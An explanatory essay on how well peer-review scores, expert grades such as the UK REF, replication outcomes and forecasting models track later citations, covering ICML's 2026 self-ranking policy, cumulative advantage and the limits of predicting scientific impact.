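ICML began using self-rankings in its review process in 2026. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference adjusts each paper's initial scores with the Isotonic Mechanism and tells area chairs the size of the change, but not its direction. Area chairs can then re-examine the reviews or recruit another reviewer. Ranking is optional. Weijie Su, who invented the mechanism and is an author of both ICML studies, was the conference's integrity chair in 2026.

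The policy is based partly on a separate result from 2023. Su and colleagues took one review score per paper, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and tested how well the adjusted score predicted the average of the paper's other scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by about 20%.

Much of this improvement probably comes from the averaging rather than from what authors know. A random ranking of two papers would contradict the reviewers half the time, and averaging the two scores would then remove some noise. If reviewers disagreed as much, relative to the differences between papers, as they did at ICLR in 2023, random rankings would cut the error by about 11%. The real rankings cut it by 15% for authors with two papers. The adjusted scores were also hardly better at identifying the 81 ranked papers that ICML chose for talks. The 81 papers with the highest adjusted scores included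 32 of them, and the 81 with the highest raw scores included 31. This test favours the raw scores because the conference used them to choose the talks.

Several statisticians and computer scientists commented on the experiment in a published discussion. In their reply, *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that authors may behave differently once rankings matter. A professor might favour a student who is about to look for a job, or use a strong paper to pull up weaker ones. In *From Authors to Reviewers*, Wang and Shi (2025) point out that the proof that authors will rank honestly covers a single conference, but authors can try different strategies year after year.

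Another objection is that the method helps prolific authors most, because longer rankings remove more noise. Wang and Shi note that it doesn't help authors with only one submission, who made up about three quarters of authors in 2023. Su and colleagues reply that 77% of papers had at least one author with several submissions. They also suggest splitting long lists by topic, which made the gains more even and reduced the error by about 21%.

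Wang and Shi prefer to use each reviewer's ranking of the papers he or she reads, since a harsh reviewer and a generous one may still agree on the order. In their main simulation, the typical error in a paper's estimated quality fell from 0.85 to 0.75 with reviewers' rankings, 0.79 with authors' rankings and 0.71 with both. But they assumed that reviewers' harshness varies by up to two points either way, a variance of 1.33, compared with an estimate of 0.24 from the NeurIPS 2014 model. When they made all reviewers equally harsh, reviewers' rankings made the estimates slightly worse.

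Su and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment to test whether authors stay honest. A conference would use some authors' rankings in its decisions and ignore others'. In May 2026 they reported that an experiment was under way at ICML, but its stated purpose was to measure how the length of a ranking affects the results.

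## Expert ratings, replication and citations: where quality and influence part

A correlation of only 0.3 between review scores and citations could mean that reviewers are judging papers badly, or that citations measure something reviewers were not judging. Conference and journal records can't show which, because citations are usually the only later outcome they contain. Grades from experts who read papers after publication provide another measure, as do attempts to repeat experiments.

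### The parts of quality that citations can reflect

In *Citations, citation indicators, and research quality*, Aksnes, Langfeldt and Wouters (2019) divide research quality into soundness, originality, scientific value and value to society. They argue that citations reflect scientific impact and relevance, with important limitations, but that there is no evidence citations reflect the other components. For example, a careful trial showing that a drug doesn't work may be sound and useful to doctors but give other researchers little to build on.

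A later survey complicates this a little. *Citation metrics covary with researchers’ assessments of the quality of their works* (Aksnes, Piro and Fossum, 2023) compared researchers' ratings of their own publications with citations. Papers rated higher for soundness, originality, scientific importance or societal impact tended to have more citations. The link was strongest for scientific importance, though still not very strong. But researchers who like one of their papers probably rate it highly on everything, and many probably knew its citation count. The links with soundness and originality may therefore partly reflect importance.

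A single review score mixes several of these components, so even a perfect reviewer's scores could fall well short of a perfect correlation with citations. For example, an infallible reviewer might give equal weight to soundness, originality and importance, while citations perfectly reflect importance and nothing else. The correlation between scores and citations would then be 1/√3, or 0.58, if the three qualities were unrelated, and 0.73 if each pair of qualities had a correlation of 0.3.

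### Experts who graded published papers

The UK regularly grades its universities' research in an exercise called the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which guides about £2 billion of funding a year. *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?* (Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues, 2022) describes how more than 1,000 experts on 34 subject panels graded 185,594 outputs, mainly journal articles, for REF 2021. Two experts scored each output separately and then agreed on a score for its originality, significance and rigour. The published grades run from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading).

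These experts graded papers that had already been published, most of which had been cited for years. Any mismatch between their grades and the citations must therefore have some cause other than a failure to predict.

*The Metric Tide*, an independent review from 2015, compared reviewers' grades in REF 2014 with citation counts. According to Thelwall and colleagues, it used about 25,000 articles published in 2008 and found a correlation of 0.2 between grades and raw citation counts, or 0.3 after adjusting the counts for field. Correlations within fields ranged from 0.7 in clinical medicine to below 0.3 in most of the social sciences, arts and humanities. The review concluded that metrics should "support, not supplant, expert judgement".

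Thelwall and colleagues repeated the test with provisional grades for 87,739 articles from 2014 to 2018. They removed duplicates within each field, which the earlier analysis had counted more than once, and adjusted each article's citations c for its field and year:

adjusted citations = ln(1 + c) / average of ln(1 + c) for the same field and year

The correlation between grades and adjusted citations was positive in all 34 fields, but it ranged from 0.02 to 0.57. It was highest in chemistry, with physics, biology and medicine also near the top, and lowest in the arts and humanities. In mathematics it was 0.35.

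Someone who knew every paper's grade in advance could predict citations with a correlation of 0.57 in chemistry but only 0.35 in mathematics. Scores from ICLR reviewers, who read papers before publication, correlated with citations at roughly 0.35 to 0.46, probably in part because acceptance brings exposure. The comparison is loose because the fields and the selection of papers differ, but it suggests that the correlations in earlier studies were weak in good part because expert opinion and citations differ, rather than because of poor forecasting.

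Some of that gap is noise. Universities submitted what they considered their best work, and 84% of the articles got three or four stars, so the grades varied too little to correlate strongly with citations. Nobody knows how reliable the grades are. If they were as reliable as a NeurIPS committee's mean scores in 2021 (0.58), correcting for attenuation would raise the correlation from 0.57 to 0.75 in chemistry and from 0.35 to 0.46 in mathematics.

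Less informative citation counts are a likelier explanation than noisy grades for the weak correlations in some fields. For noise alone to reduce a true correlation of 0.75 to 0.10, the grades' reliability would have to be about 0.02, which is implausibly close to grading at random. The Web of Science, a large citation database, covered about 10% to 30% of the arts and humanities outputs that universities submitted to REF 2014, compared with 90% to 95% in the natural sciences. Citation counts that leave out most books miss much of the discussion in fields such as history.

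Other features of the REF raise the correlation. For the social science panels, signs of four-star work include being "a primary or essential point of reference" and having a formative influence on the field's intellectual agenda. These describe influence, so the grades partly measure the same thing as citations. Eleven panels could also consult citation data when the two readers disagreed.

Thelwall and colleagues also looked for a citation count high enough to guarantee quality, and found none. No field's 25 most cited articles all received four stars, although seven fields came close. In most fields these articles averaged below 3.5 stars, so even an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to fall short of the top grade.

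### Why departments agree better than papers

Studies of whole departments have found much higher correlations than *The Metric Tide* did. For example, *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) lists a correlation of 0.81 between music departments' ratings in 2001 and their average citations, but only 0.46 for individual citation counts.

Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, argue that *The Metric Tide* should have tested citations by institution rather than by paper, because the REF is meant to assess institutions. Citations that misjudge single papers may still be accurate on average because the errors cancel out. For each university and field in REF 2014, they compared the share of outputs rated four stars with the share of papers in the most cited 10% worldwide. The correlation was 0.86 in physics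 and above 0.8 in economics, clinical medicine, chemistry and public health.

A simple model shows how averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose differences between departments account for 10% of the variation in both grades and log citations. Suppose also that the correlation between grades and log citations is 0.9 for departments' underlying averages and 0.25 for papers within a department.

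| Papers averaged per department | Correlation between grades and citations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.85 |

Averaging raises the correlation only because departments differ in ways that affect both measures. If universities drew their papers at random from a common pool, the correlation would stay at 0.32 however many papers were averaged for each department. A high correlation between departments therefore shows that departments with good grades also have well-cited papers, but not that citations identify the good papers within a department. Reputation could also raise the correlation if both panel members and citing authors trust work from famous departments.

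Comparing totals instead of averages raises correlations further, because large departments have more top-graded papers and more highly cited ones. In mathematics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.39 for shares but 0.96 for totals. When they simulated two unrelated measures of quality and multiplied both by the size of the institution, the totals had a correlation of up to 0.7 or 0.8.

These correlations can hide large changes in funding. In biology, the totals correlated at 0.98, but replacing grades with citations would have changed the number of four-star papers by more than 32% at half of the institutions. In physics, the equivalent figure was 12%. Each four-star output was worth roughly £10,000 a year.

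Traag and Waltman estimate that a second panel would also have changed many results by 10% to 15%, so citations in physics could replace the panel about as well as another panel could. But they had to assume how noisy the grades were, because nobody had repeated the REF's grading with a second panel, as NeurIPS had repeated its reviewing with a second committee. Panel members may also have looked at citations, which would make grades and citations agree more closely without making either more accurate.

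When grades and citations differ, no third measure of true quality can show which is right. Traag (2025) calls this the fundamental problem in research evaluation. Traag and Waltman do not propose replacing the panels even in physics, partly because universities and researchers would then pursue citations for their own sake.

The next exercise, REF 2029, still relies on expert review, with research outputs making up 55% of the assessment (REF 2029, 2025). In January 2026, the guidance on outputs let the panels decide their approach to citation data (REF 2029, 2025). The panels' final criteria, published on 11 November 2026, include definitions of quality that all four main panels share for the first time (REF 2029, 2026).

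### Citations of papers that fail to replicate

Replication, repeating a study with new data, tests soundness more directly than a panel's opinion does. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) analysed 80 papers whose experiments had been repeated by three projects. The papers came from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Half had failed to replicate, meaning the new study did not find a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

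By the end of 2019, papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The article's phrase "cited 153 times less" means 153 fewer citations, not a ratio. The test statistic implies a margin of error of about 86 citations. The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it did not clearly narrow after the failed replications were published. Of the later citing papers that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could check, only 12% acknowledged the failure.

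Experts had some idea which results were weak. Before each replication, researchers bet on the outcome in a prediction market, where a higher price meant they thought success was more likely. The prices predicted the outcomes fairly well, and papers with lower prices had more citations.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers and editors may apply lower standards to interesting results, though they acknowledge that they cannot test this with their data. A journal could produce the same pattern without lowering its standards for any paper. Suppose excitement and soundness are unrelated among submissions, and a journal scores each paper on excitement, soundness and chance, weighted equally, and accepts the top tenth. Among the accepted papers, excitement and soundness would then correlate at −0.38, because a paper that is weak on one usually has to be strong on the other to get in.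 If exciting papers attract more citations, the unsound papers in leading journals would have more citations than the sound ones, even though unsoundness itself attracts no citations.

The size of the gap is also open to dispute. It was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, which contributed only 21 papers, 8 of which failed to replicate. With so few papers and such uneven citation counts, a few famous studies could account for much of the gap. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy note that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020) found only a small, statistically insignificant gap in the psychology project alone. The projects usually repeated just one study from each paper, so a failed replication did not always concern the result that other researchers were citing.

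Larger studies have found little relation in either direction. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality in the behavioural and brain sciences*, used 190 replication attempts and statistical tests from 45,144 articles. Citations only weakly and inconsistently predicted whether articles reported their statistics accurately, how strong the evidence was and whether the results replicated, and the relation was sometimes negative. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a computer model to estimate how likely 14,126 psychology papers were to replicate, and found no relation between these estimates and the papers' citations. The result depends on the model's estimates, but the sample includes nearly every paper that six leading journals published over 20 years.

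The claim that unsound papers generally attract more citations is therefore doubtful. But there is also little reason to treat a high citation count as evidence that a finding in psychology or economics will replicate.

The REF results do not contradict this, because the panels graded significance and originality as well as rigour. Their grades could therefore agree with citations even if citations reflected only significance. The replication studies come mostly from experimental social science. Citations may track soundness better in chemistry, where other laboratories often have to make a method work before they can build on it.

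### Novel papers and slow recognition

The link between originality and citations depends on how long after publication citations are counted. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, examined research articles from 2001 across all disciplines in the Web of Science. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list paired journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs that rarely had sources in common. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations in the long run, but less likely to be among the most cited in the first few years. Their citation counts also varied more, and great success remained unlikely even for them.

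Many tests of reviewers count citations for three years or less, which is too short to capture the influence of novel work that is recognised slowly. Reviewers who identified such work and scored it highly would look like poor forecasters. Slow recognition may partly explain why originality ratings at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine* were almost unrelated to citations, although those ratings were also very noisy.

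*Citations* (2016) draws a related distinction between short-term and long-term citations. Early citations reflect a claim's use at the research front, where many claims do not last, while later ones can show that a claim has become part of established knowledge. On this view, waiting longer makes a citation count more complete but also changes what it measures.

Reviewers don't seem hostile to novelty in general. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, studied about 27,000 manuscripts submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. They too measured novelty from pairs of journals in the reference list, counting rare pairs as novel. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth. Editors favoured more novel manuscripts even when reviewers' recommendations were similar.

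The journals favoured conventional manuscripts even more strongly, by 16.3 points between the top and bottom fifths. A paper can be both novel and conventional on these measures, because novelty depends on its most unusual pairs of sources and conventionality on its typical ones. The journals mainly preferred papers that added something unusual to a familiar body of work.

This does not fit easily with another finding by Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, that novel papers tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected. The difference may arise partly because they looked for pairings nobody had made before, while Teplitskiy and colleagues looked for rare ones. Also, authors may not send their strangest work to journals like *Cell*, in which case a study of submissions there would miss it. Neither measure takes account of the paper's text, so a new idea that draws on familiar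 sources counts as conventional.

### Verdict or attention

Citations are arguably the research community's judgement of a paper. Each REF assessor had about 370 outputs to grade in about a year, and usually only two assessors scored each output. A citation count combines the choices of everyone who later wrote on the topic, some of whom tried to use the paper's results. Citation counts agree with expert grades to some extent in every field that Thelwall and colleagues examined.

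The opposing view is that citations mostly measure attention. In a survey described by Social Science Space, authors in 15 fields explained why they had cited particular papers. For more than half of roughly 17,000 references, they said the cited paper had little or no influence on them.

Such references would distort a ranking of papers only if some papers received a larger proportion of them than others. In the survey, the most highly cited papers received a smaller proportion. *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, the journal article about the survey, reports that references to these papers were two to three times as likely as others to reflect a substantial influence. The opposite would be expected if famous papers were the ones most often cited to support a point without being read closely.

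That makes citation counts a better measure of influence than the many empty references suggest, but not a better measure of quality. Search engines often display citation counts beside their results, and a co-author of the study writes on the LSE Impact of Social Science blog (2022) that these counts affect what researchers read and how they read it. Potentially influential papers may go unread for reasons unrelated to their quality, and the papers that lose out this way outnumber those that gain by about nine to one. A highly cited paper may have influenced the people who cite it partly because its citation count persuaded them to read it carefully.

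## Chance and early success in the growth of citations

If citation counts influence what researchers read, a paper's eventual total depends partly on who happened to notice it first. No reviewer can know that in advance, so even a perfect judge of quality would mispredict citations. The more strongly early citations attract later ones, the larger these errors would be.

### Success that breeds success

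The sociologist Robert Merton (1968), in *The Matthew Effect in Science*, drew on interviews in which Nobel laureates repeatedly said that famous scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little for comparable work. He named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton thought that a famous name also makes work more visible, which matters because scientists read so little of what is published. One study he cites found that a chemist typically read about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals.

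Merton wrote about scientists' reputations. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied a similar idea to papers in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976). In his model, a paper's chance of receiving the next citation is proportional to the number it already has. An uncited paper would then never be cited, so Price counts publication as the first citation. He called the process cumulative advantage, and physicists call it preferential attachment.

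When citations attract more citations, early luck can leave equally good papers with very different totals. Suppose two equally good papers appear on the same topic, and each of the next 100 papers on that topic cites one of them. Each of the two starts with one point and gains another with every citation, and its chance of getting the next citation is its share of the points. The first citation is therefore a coin toss. The paper that gets it has a two-thirds chance of getting the second, and if it gets that too, a three-quarters chance of getting the third. After 100 citations, every split from 100–0 to 0–100 is equally likely. In about half of cases, one paper ends up with at least three times as many citations as the other. If each citation were a separate coin toss, this would happen in fewer than one in a million cases.

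The example exaggerates the effect of early luck, because researchers also find papers through colleagues, conferences and searches, whatever the citation count. If this steady attention has the same effect as ten citations for each paper rather than one, the typical distance from an even split falls from 29 citations to 12, compared with 5 if a coin toss decided each citation. Early luck therefore matters most for papers that researchers are unlikely to find in other ways.

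Price used a simple model to calculate how citations would be distributed among a large group of equal papers. A paper with n citations has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of getting another, and the first time it fails to get one, it stops being cited. Out of 1,000 such papers, 500 should end with no citations, while 100 should reach at least 9, 10 at least 99 and one at least 999. The top ten papers would typically hold about 45% of all the citations, although all the papers started with the same chances.

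A heavy-tailed distribution of citations therefore does not prove that papers differ greatly in merit. It could arise among papers of equal merit, or from a system that greatly rewards small differences in quality. Distinguishing these explanations would require releasing the same papers several times and seeing whether the same ones succeeded.

### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how seeing other people's choices affects which songs become popular. Nobody has run this kind of experiment with papers. On a website, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the others could also see how often earlier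 participants had downloaded each song.

Salganik and colleagues divided this second group at random into eight "worlds". Each world started with no downloads, and participants saw only the download counts from their own world. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made the counts harder to ignore.

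In every world, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than among people who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment.

Each song's popularity in the independent group, where nobody could see anyone else's choices, also served as a measure of its quality. On average, better songs did better in the eight worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone who knew the quality of every song could have ruled out most of the failures but could not have predicted which of the good songs would be the hit.

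False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, researchers secretly reversed the songs' apparent popularity. Most songs that appeared popular later became popular, though the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

The experiments show that social influence can make success unpredictable, but they don't show how unpredictable citations are. Downloading a song is free and a matter of taste, while researchers often cite a paper because they need its method or result, and they may stop using a method that fails. Citations should therefore depend more on merit than downloads do. But participants could look through all 48 songs, whereas researchers face thousands of papers and have more reason to rely on what others have noticed. Salganik and colleagues also expect social influence to be stronger in real markets,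 where people discuss their choices and companies advertise.

Another difference is that the songs' quality was measured by the taste of the same population that later chose among them. When reviewers judge a paper's quality, their opinion can differ from that of the researchers who might cite it, even before anyone sees a citation count. One should therefore expect quality to limit a paper's success more loosely than a song's.

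The closest thing to rerunning a paper's citation history is comparing two very similar papers. Golosovsky (2019), in *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers*, describes two companion papers on genetic variation in fruit flies that Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby published together in 1966. By 2018, the one listing Lewontin first had about 900 citations, and the one listing Hubby first had about 500. Golosovsky attributes the gap to Lewontin's greater fame at the time, which gave his paper a head start that it never lost. But the papers reported different parts of the work, and more researchers may have needed the part in Lewontin's paper.

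### How much of success anyone could forecast

Forecasts can fail because the forecaster knows too little or because the outcome depends on chance. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, separate the two by imagining a forecaster who knows everything relevant about an item before its release. They call this knowledge skill, Q, and the eventual success S. The share of variation in success that remains is

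F = average variance of S among items with the same Q / total variance of S

The best possible forecast then explains a share 1 − F of the variation in success, written R². R² would be 0 if success were all luck and could reach 1 if it were all skill.

Martin and colleagues tried to get as close to this limit as they could on Twitter, where they had far more data than anyone has on papers. They forecast how often users would share each of 852 million posts containing links. Their best model had an R² of 0.48 on a subset of posts with unusually complete information. The content of a post was almost no help in forecasting. The average success of the user's earlier posts predicted sharing nearly as well as everything else combined, much as authors' publication records predicted citations at the economics journals.

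The researchers then simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users, like an infection that each person may pass on to followers. They started the same post from the same user 1,000 times and measured how much the results differed. When all posts were equally appealing, a forecaster who knew the appeal and the starting user could reach an R² of about 0.93. When appeal varied by 15% around its average, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's appeal exactly. The most appealing posts caused the largest cascades, and those varied most from one run to the next.

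The general argument applies to papers, but these numbers do not, because Martin and colleagues measured errors in raw counts, which a few huge cascades can dominate. Most studies of reviewers use logarithms or ranks instead. Even if the same limit applied to papers, reviewers would be far below it. An R² of 0.48 corresponds to a correlation of 0.69, while reviewers achieve roughly 0.3 to 0.5 when a study includes rejected papers.

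Golosovsky simulated citations using a model fitted to physics papers from 1984. He gave 4,000 papers the same fitness, a number that represents everything about a paper that attracts citations, so any differences in their citation counts over 25 simulated years came from chance.

| Average citations for papers of this fitness | One in ten has fewer than | One in ten has more than |
|---|---|---|
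| 10 | 3 | 18 |
| 100 | 54 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 680 | 1,150 |

Citation counts for equally fit papers vary more in absolute terms when fitness is higher, as Martin and colleagues found for posts, but less in relative terms. Luck alone is therefore very unlikely to explain why one paper has 1,000 citations and another has 100, but it could easily explain why one has 18 and another has 3.

These ranges allow a rough estimate of how reliable citation counts are. Chance produces a standard deviation in log citations of about 0.6 among papers worth 10 citations and about 0.36 among those worth 100. If log citations across a field have a standard deviation of about 1.2, chance accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the variance. Someone who knew every paper's fitness could then make forecasts that correlate with log citations at about 0.86 to 0.95.

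Chance of this kind therefore does little to explain why reviewers' judgements correlate so weakly with later citations. But fitness is much broader than quality. Golosovsky thinks it also depends on the journal, the research group's reputation, the number of researchers in the area and how timely the topic is. He bases his definition of fitness on the citations a paper receives directly, rather than through other papers that cite it. If a prominent group happens to adopt a paper early and mentions it in talks, the resulting citations may raise the paper's estimated fitness even though they were due to luck. Someone who judged quality perfectly would therefore still predict citations much less accurately than someone who knew each paper's fitness.

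### What the first citations add

A paper's first citations reveal much that reviewers cannot know. Martin and colleagues call a forecast that uses them "peeking". Such a forecast predicts a paper's later success from its early success, which is useful to someone deciding what to read but not to someone deciding what to publish.

Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016), in *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, show that success is much easier to predict for papers already published than for new ones. Using about 2 million computer science papers, they predicted which ones would have enough citations in five years to count towards an author's h-index. An author with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Their F₁ score, which is 1 when a model finds every success and raises no false alarms, was 0.99 for papers that were already out and 0.77 for new ones.

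Some of the accuracy of citation forecasts is arithmetic. A citation total can never fall, so a paper with 40 citations today will have at least 40 in five years. *On the predictability of future impact in science* (2013) makes this objection to forecasts of the h-index, after testing one on the careers of 762 scientists. A better test counts only the citations that arrive after the forecast.

### A formula for a paper's citation history

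Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, proposed a formula for how any paper's citations grow. They combined three assumptions: papers with more citations attract more, interest in every paper eventually fades, and papers differ in fitness. The number of citations t years after publication is then

c(t) = m × [exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1]

- **λ**, relative fitness, is how strongly researchers respond to the paper compared with others.
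- **μ**, immediacy, sets the timing. The paper collects the bulk of its citations in about exp(μ) years.
- **σ**, longevity, is how slowly interest fades.
- **m** is the average number of references in a new paper, which they set at 30 for every paper.
- **Φ** is the cumulative bell curve, which rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages.

When a paper is very old, Φ is 1 and the total is m × (exp(λ) − 1), so the final count depends only on fitness, λ. It is about 52 citations for λ = 1, 192 for λ = 2 and 573 for λ = 3. The count rises exponentially with λ because of cumulative advantage.

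The table applies the formula to two invented papers. Both have σ = 1, but A has a fitness of 1 and an exp(μ) of two years, while B has a fitness of 2 and an exp(μ) of five years.

| Years after publication | Citations of A | Citations of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 13 |
| 5 | 38 | 52 |
| 10 | 47 | 106 |
| 30 | 51 | 176 |

Paper A looks better after two years, but B will end up with more than three times as many citations. The formula is meant to detect such cases from the shape of the citation curve as well as its height.

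Wang, Song and Barabási tested their model on papers that the *Physical Review* journals published in the 1960s. They fitted the model's three numbers to each paper's first five years of citations, then forecast the paper's total 25 years later. The true count fell within the predicted range for 93.5% of the papers. Three older growth models underestimated the counts for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

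The 93.5% shows that the ranges were about as wide as they needed to be. It is little evidence of their precision, since a forecaster can always capture more outcomes by widening the ranges. Predicting which of two papers will be cited more requires ranges narrow enough not to overlap.

Wang, Mei and Hicks (2014) repeated the analysis in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"*. For 14.75% of papers, the fitted values were impossibly large, with μ above 5 and λ above 10, and the forecasts were very wrong. With time in years, μ = 5 means that a paper takes about 148 years to collect most of its citations, and λ = 10 implies a final count of about 660,000. They concluded that the model predicted long-term citations less accurately than short-term citation counts alone.

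In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's creators blame overfitting, which means fitting random variation in the data as well as the underlying pattern. Five years of citations provide very little data for estimating the model's three parameters. While a paper's citation count is still rising, the data may fit a modest paper that is about to peak as well as a hugely cited one that has barely started. The usual remedy, regularisation, favours typical values unless the data strongly suggest otherwise. The creators maintain that the model predicts better than short-term citation counts with or without regularisation.

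The choice of error measure could explain why the two sides disagree about that last point. Because fitness enters the formula exponentially, a few wildly wrong forecasts can make the average error large even if most forecasts are good. Anyone using the unregularised formula on a young paper should first check that the fitted values make sense.

Golosovsky is more pessimistic about long forecasts of any kind. In his model, chance gains in citations bring further citations, so errors grow with time. He calls long-term prediction "almost futile" and limits useful forecasts to two to three years. This is compatible with the successful 25-year forecast because that forecast gave a range for each paper, and his own simulations also produce usable ranges once fitness is known. But estimating fitness takes two or three years of citations, and by then many decisions about a paper's authors have already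 been made.

### Newman's forecasts after five years

Most forecasts of citations are tested on papers whose later citation counts are already known. In *Prediction of highly cited papers* (2013), the physicist Mark Newman instead checked predictions he had made five years earlier about papers in network science, the study of systems such as the web and social groups.

In Price's model, the first papers in a new field have a large advantage whatever their content, because they start collecting citations when there is little else to cite. A high total may mean only that a paper was early, so Newman compared each of 2,407 papers with others published around the same time. He calculated how many standard deviations each paper's citation count was above the average for that group, then took the fifty papers with the highest scores, leaving out any with fewer than five citations.

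| Papers | Median new citations, 2008 to 2013 | Median growth in total citations |
|---|---|---|
| Newman's fifty | 238 | 5.24 times |
| The fifty most cited in 2008 | 376 | 2.48 times |
| Random groups of fifty with the same combined total | 15.7 | 2.23 times |
| All 2,407 | 10 | 2.00 times |

Newman emphasises that his fifty papers received 15 times as many new citations as the random groups, which had started with the same number. But the groups were equal only in their total of 10,356 citations. Two founding papers of the field each had more than 2,500 citations in 2008, so a random group could reach that total by including both and many obscure papers. The typical paper in a random group therefore started with far fewer citations than the typical paper in Newman's fifty.

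The growth figures give a fairer comparison. For each citation they had in 2008, Newman's papers typically gained 4.24 more, and those in the random groups gained 1.23. The ratio is about 3.4 rather than 15, which is still impressive for such a simple method. Publishing the predictions may have brought the papers some extra readers, but this could hardly explain such a large gap.

Newman's method is for finding papers on the rise. One of his picks, a 2006 paper by Ohtsuki and colleagues, had 63 citations in 2008 and 437 in 2013. Picking the papers that already had the most citations would have been a better way to find those with the most future citations.

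### First-year citations against publication venue

Church and colleagues compared how well a paper's early citations and the journal or conference that accepted it predict its later citations. For 3,710 computational linguistics papers from 2016, citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2019 and 0.75 with citations in 2021. Publication in a particular venue had a correlation of at most 0.14 with citations in each year from 2016 to 2019.

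This contrast greatly understates the value of knowing the venue. The calculation takes one venue at a time and gives each paper a 1 if it appeared there and a 0 if it did not. A small venue cannot have a high correlation on this measure. The journal *TACL*, for example, published only 45 of the papers. They averaged 70.5 citations in 2020, compared with 9.9 for all the papers, yet that sevenfold difference amounts to a correlation of only about 0.11. (One very highly cited paper accounts for much of the difference.)

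Average citations in 2020 are easier to interpret.

| Papers from 2016 | Number | Average citations in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 1,111 | 3.8 |
| ACL, main conference | 377 | 18.7 |
| EMNLP, another leading conference | 269 | 25.8 |
| No citations in 2017 | 953 | 1.0 |
| 3 or more citations in 2017 | 1,550 | 21.6 |
| 10 or more citations in 2017 | 481 | 57.0 |

Venue clearly helps predict a paper's later success, but early citations help more. Papers with three citations in their first year were about as successful as papers at the leading conferences, and there were several times as many of them. Church and colleagues also combined the two predictors in a single model, in which early citations mattered much more. That model probably understates the importance of venue, since appearing at a leading conference also brings citations in the first year.

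One proposal is that authors post their papers online and that conferences concentrate on reviewing papers that have impressive early citations or that established researchers nominate. Reviewers had to judge the papers a year or more before these citations existed, so comparing their judgements with early citations does not show that they have poor foresight.

The proposal could also make early citations a less reliable sign of quality. Early and later citations may correlate because good papers attract both, or because early citations bring later ones. Church and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations. In the music experiments, sorting songs by popularity made success more unequal and less predictable. If researchers chose what to read by first-year citations, those citations might predict later ones even better but reflect quality less. Church and colleagues acknowledge the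 risk of a rich-get-richer effect.

### Papers recognised late

Early citation counts do not identify papers whose importance becomes clear only later, which bibliometricians call sleeping beauties. Wang, Song and Barabási give the example of work by the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, whose citations rose sharply four decades after publication, when network science emerged. Similarly, older papers on superconductivity received a burst of citations after physicists discovered high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s. The formula cannot forecast either case, because the cause lay outside the papers' citation histories. Reviewers could have predicted these citations only if they had foreseen the later discoveries.

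Papers that go uncited at first and are heavily cited later are rare, at least over short periods. Church and colleagues count 265,090 biomedical papers from 2016 that had no citations in 2017. These papers averaged 1.4 citations in 2020, and only about 47 of them, or one in 5,600, had 47 or more that year. Four years is too short to show how many will become heavily cited after decades.

Wang, Song and Barabási find that early citations correlate with long-term citations for most papers, but not for those that are eventually cited most. They attribute this to the slow recognition of novel work. Early citations would therefore help a committee judge ordinary papers, but would be least reliable for identifying the most successful ones, which it would most regret missing.

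It is also hard to predict when in a career a scientist will publish their most cited paper. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, found that it is equally likely to be any paper in the sequence they publish. For someone with 50 papers, the first and the last each have a 2% chance of being the most cited. A scientist's record can help forecast how many citations their papers will receive on average, but not which one will be cited most.

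## Language models that forecast citations from a paper's text

A paper's first citations help to predict its later ones, but reviewers and editors have to decide before it has any. A language model can make a forecast at that point from the title and abstract, or from the full paper. It either rates the paper's likely influence or picks which of two papers will be cited more.

Researchers forecast citations long before language models existed. In 2008, for example, Lokker and colleagues published a statistical model for clinical papers that used facts such as how many databases indexed a paper. Language models can use a paper's wording, but a model trained on much of the internet may already contain information about how influential the paper became.

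### Learning from pairs of papers

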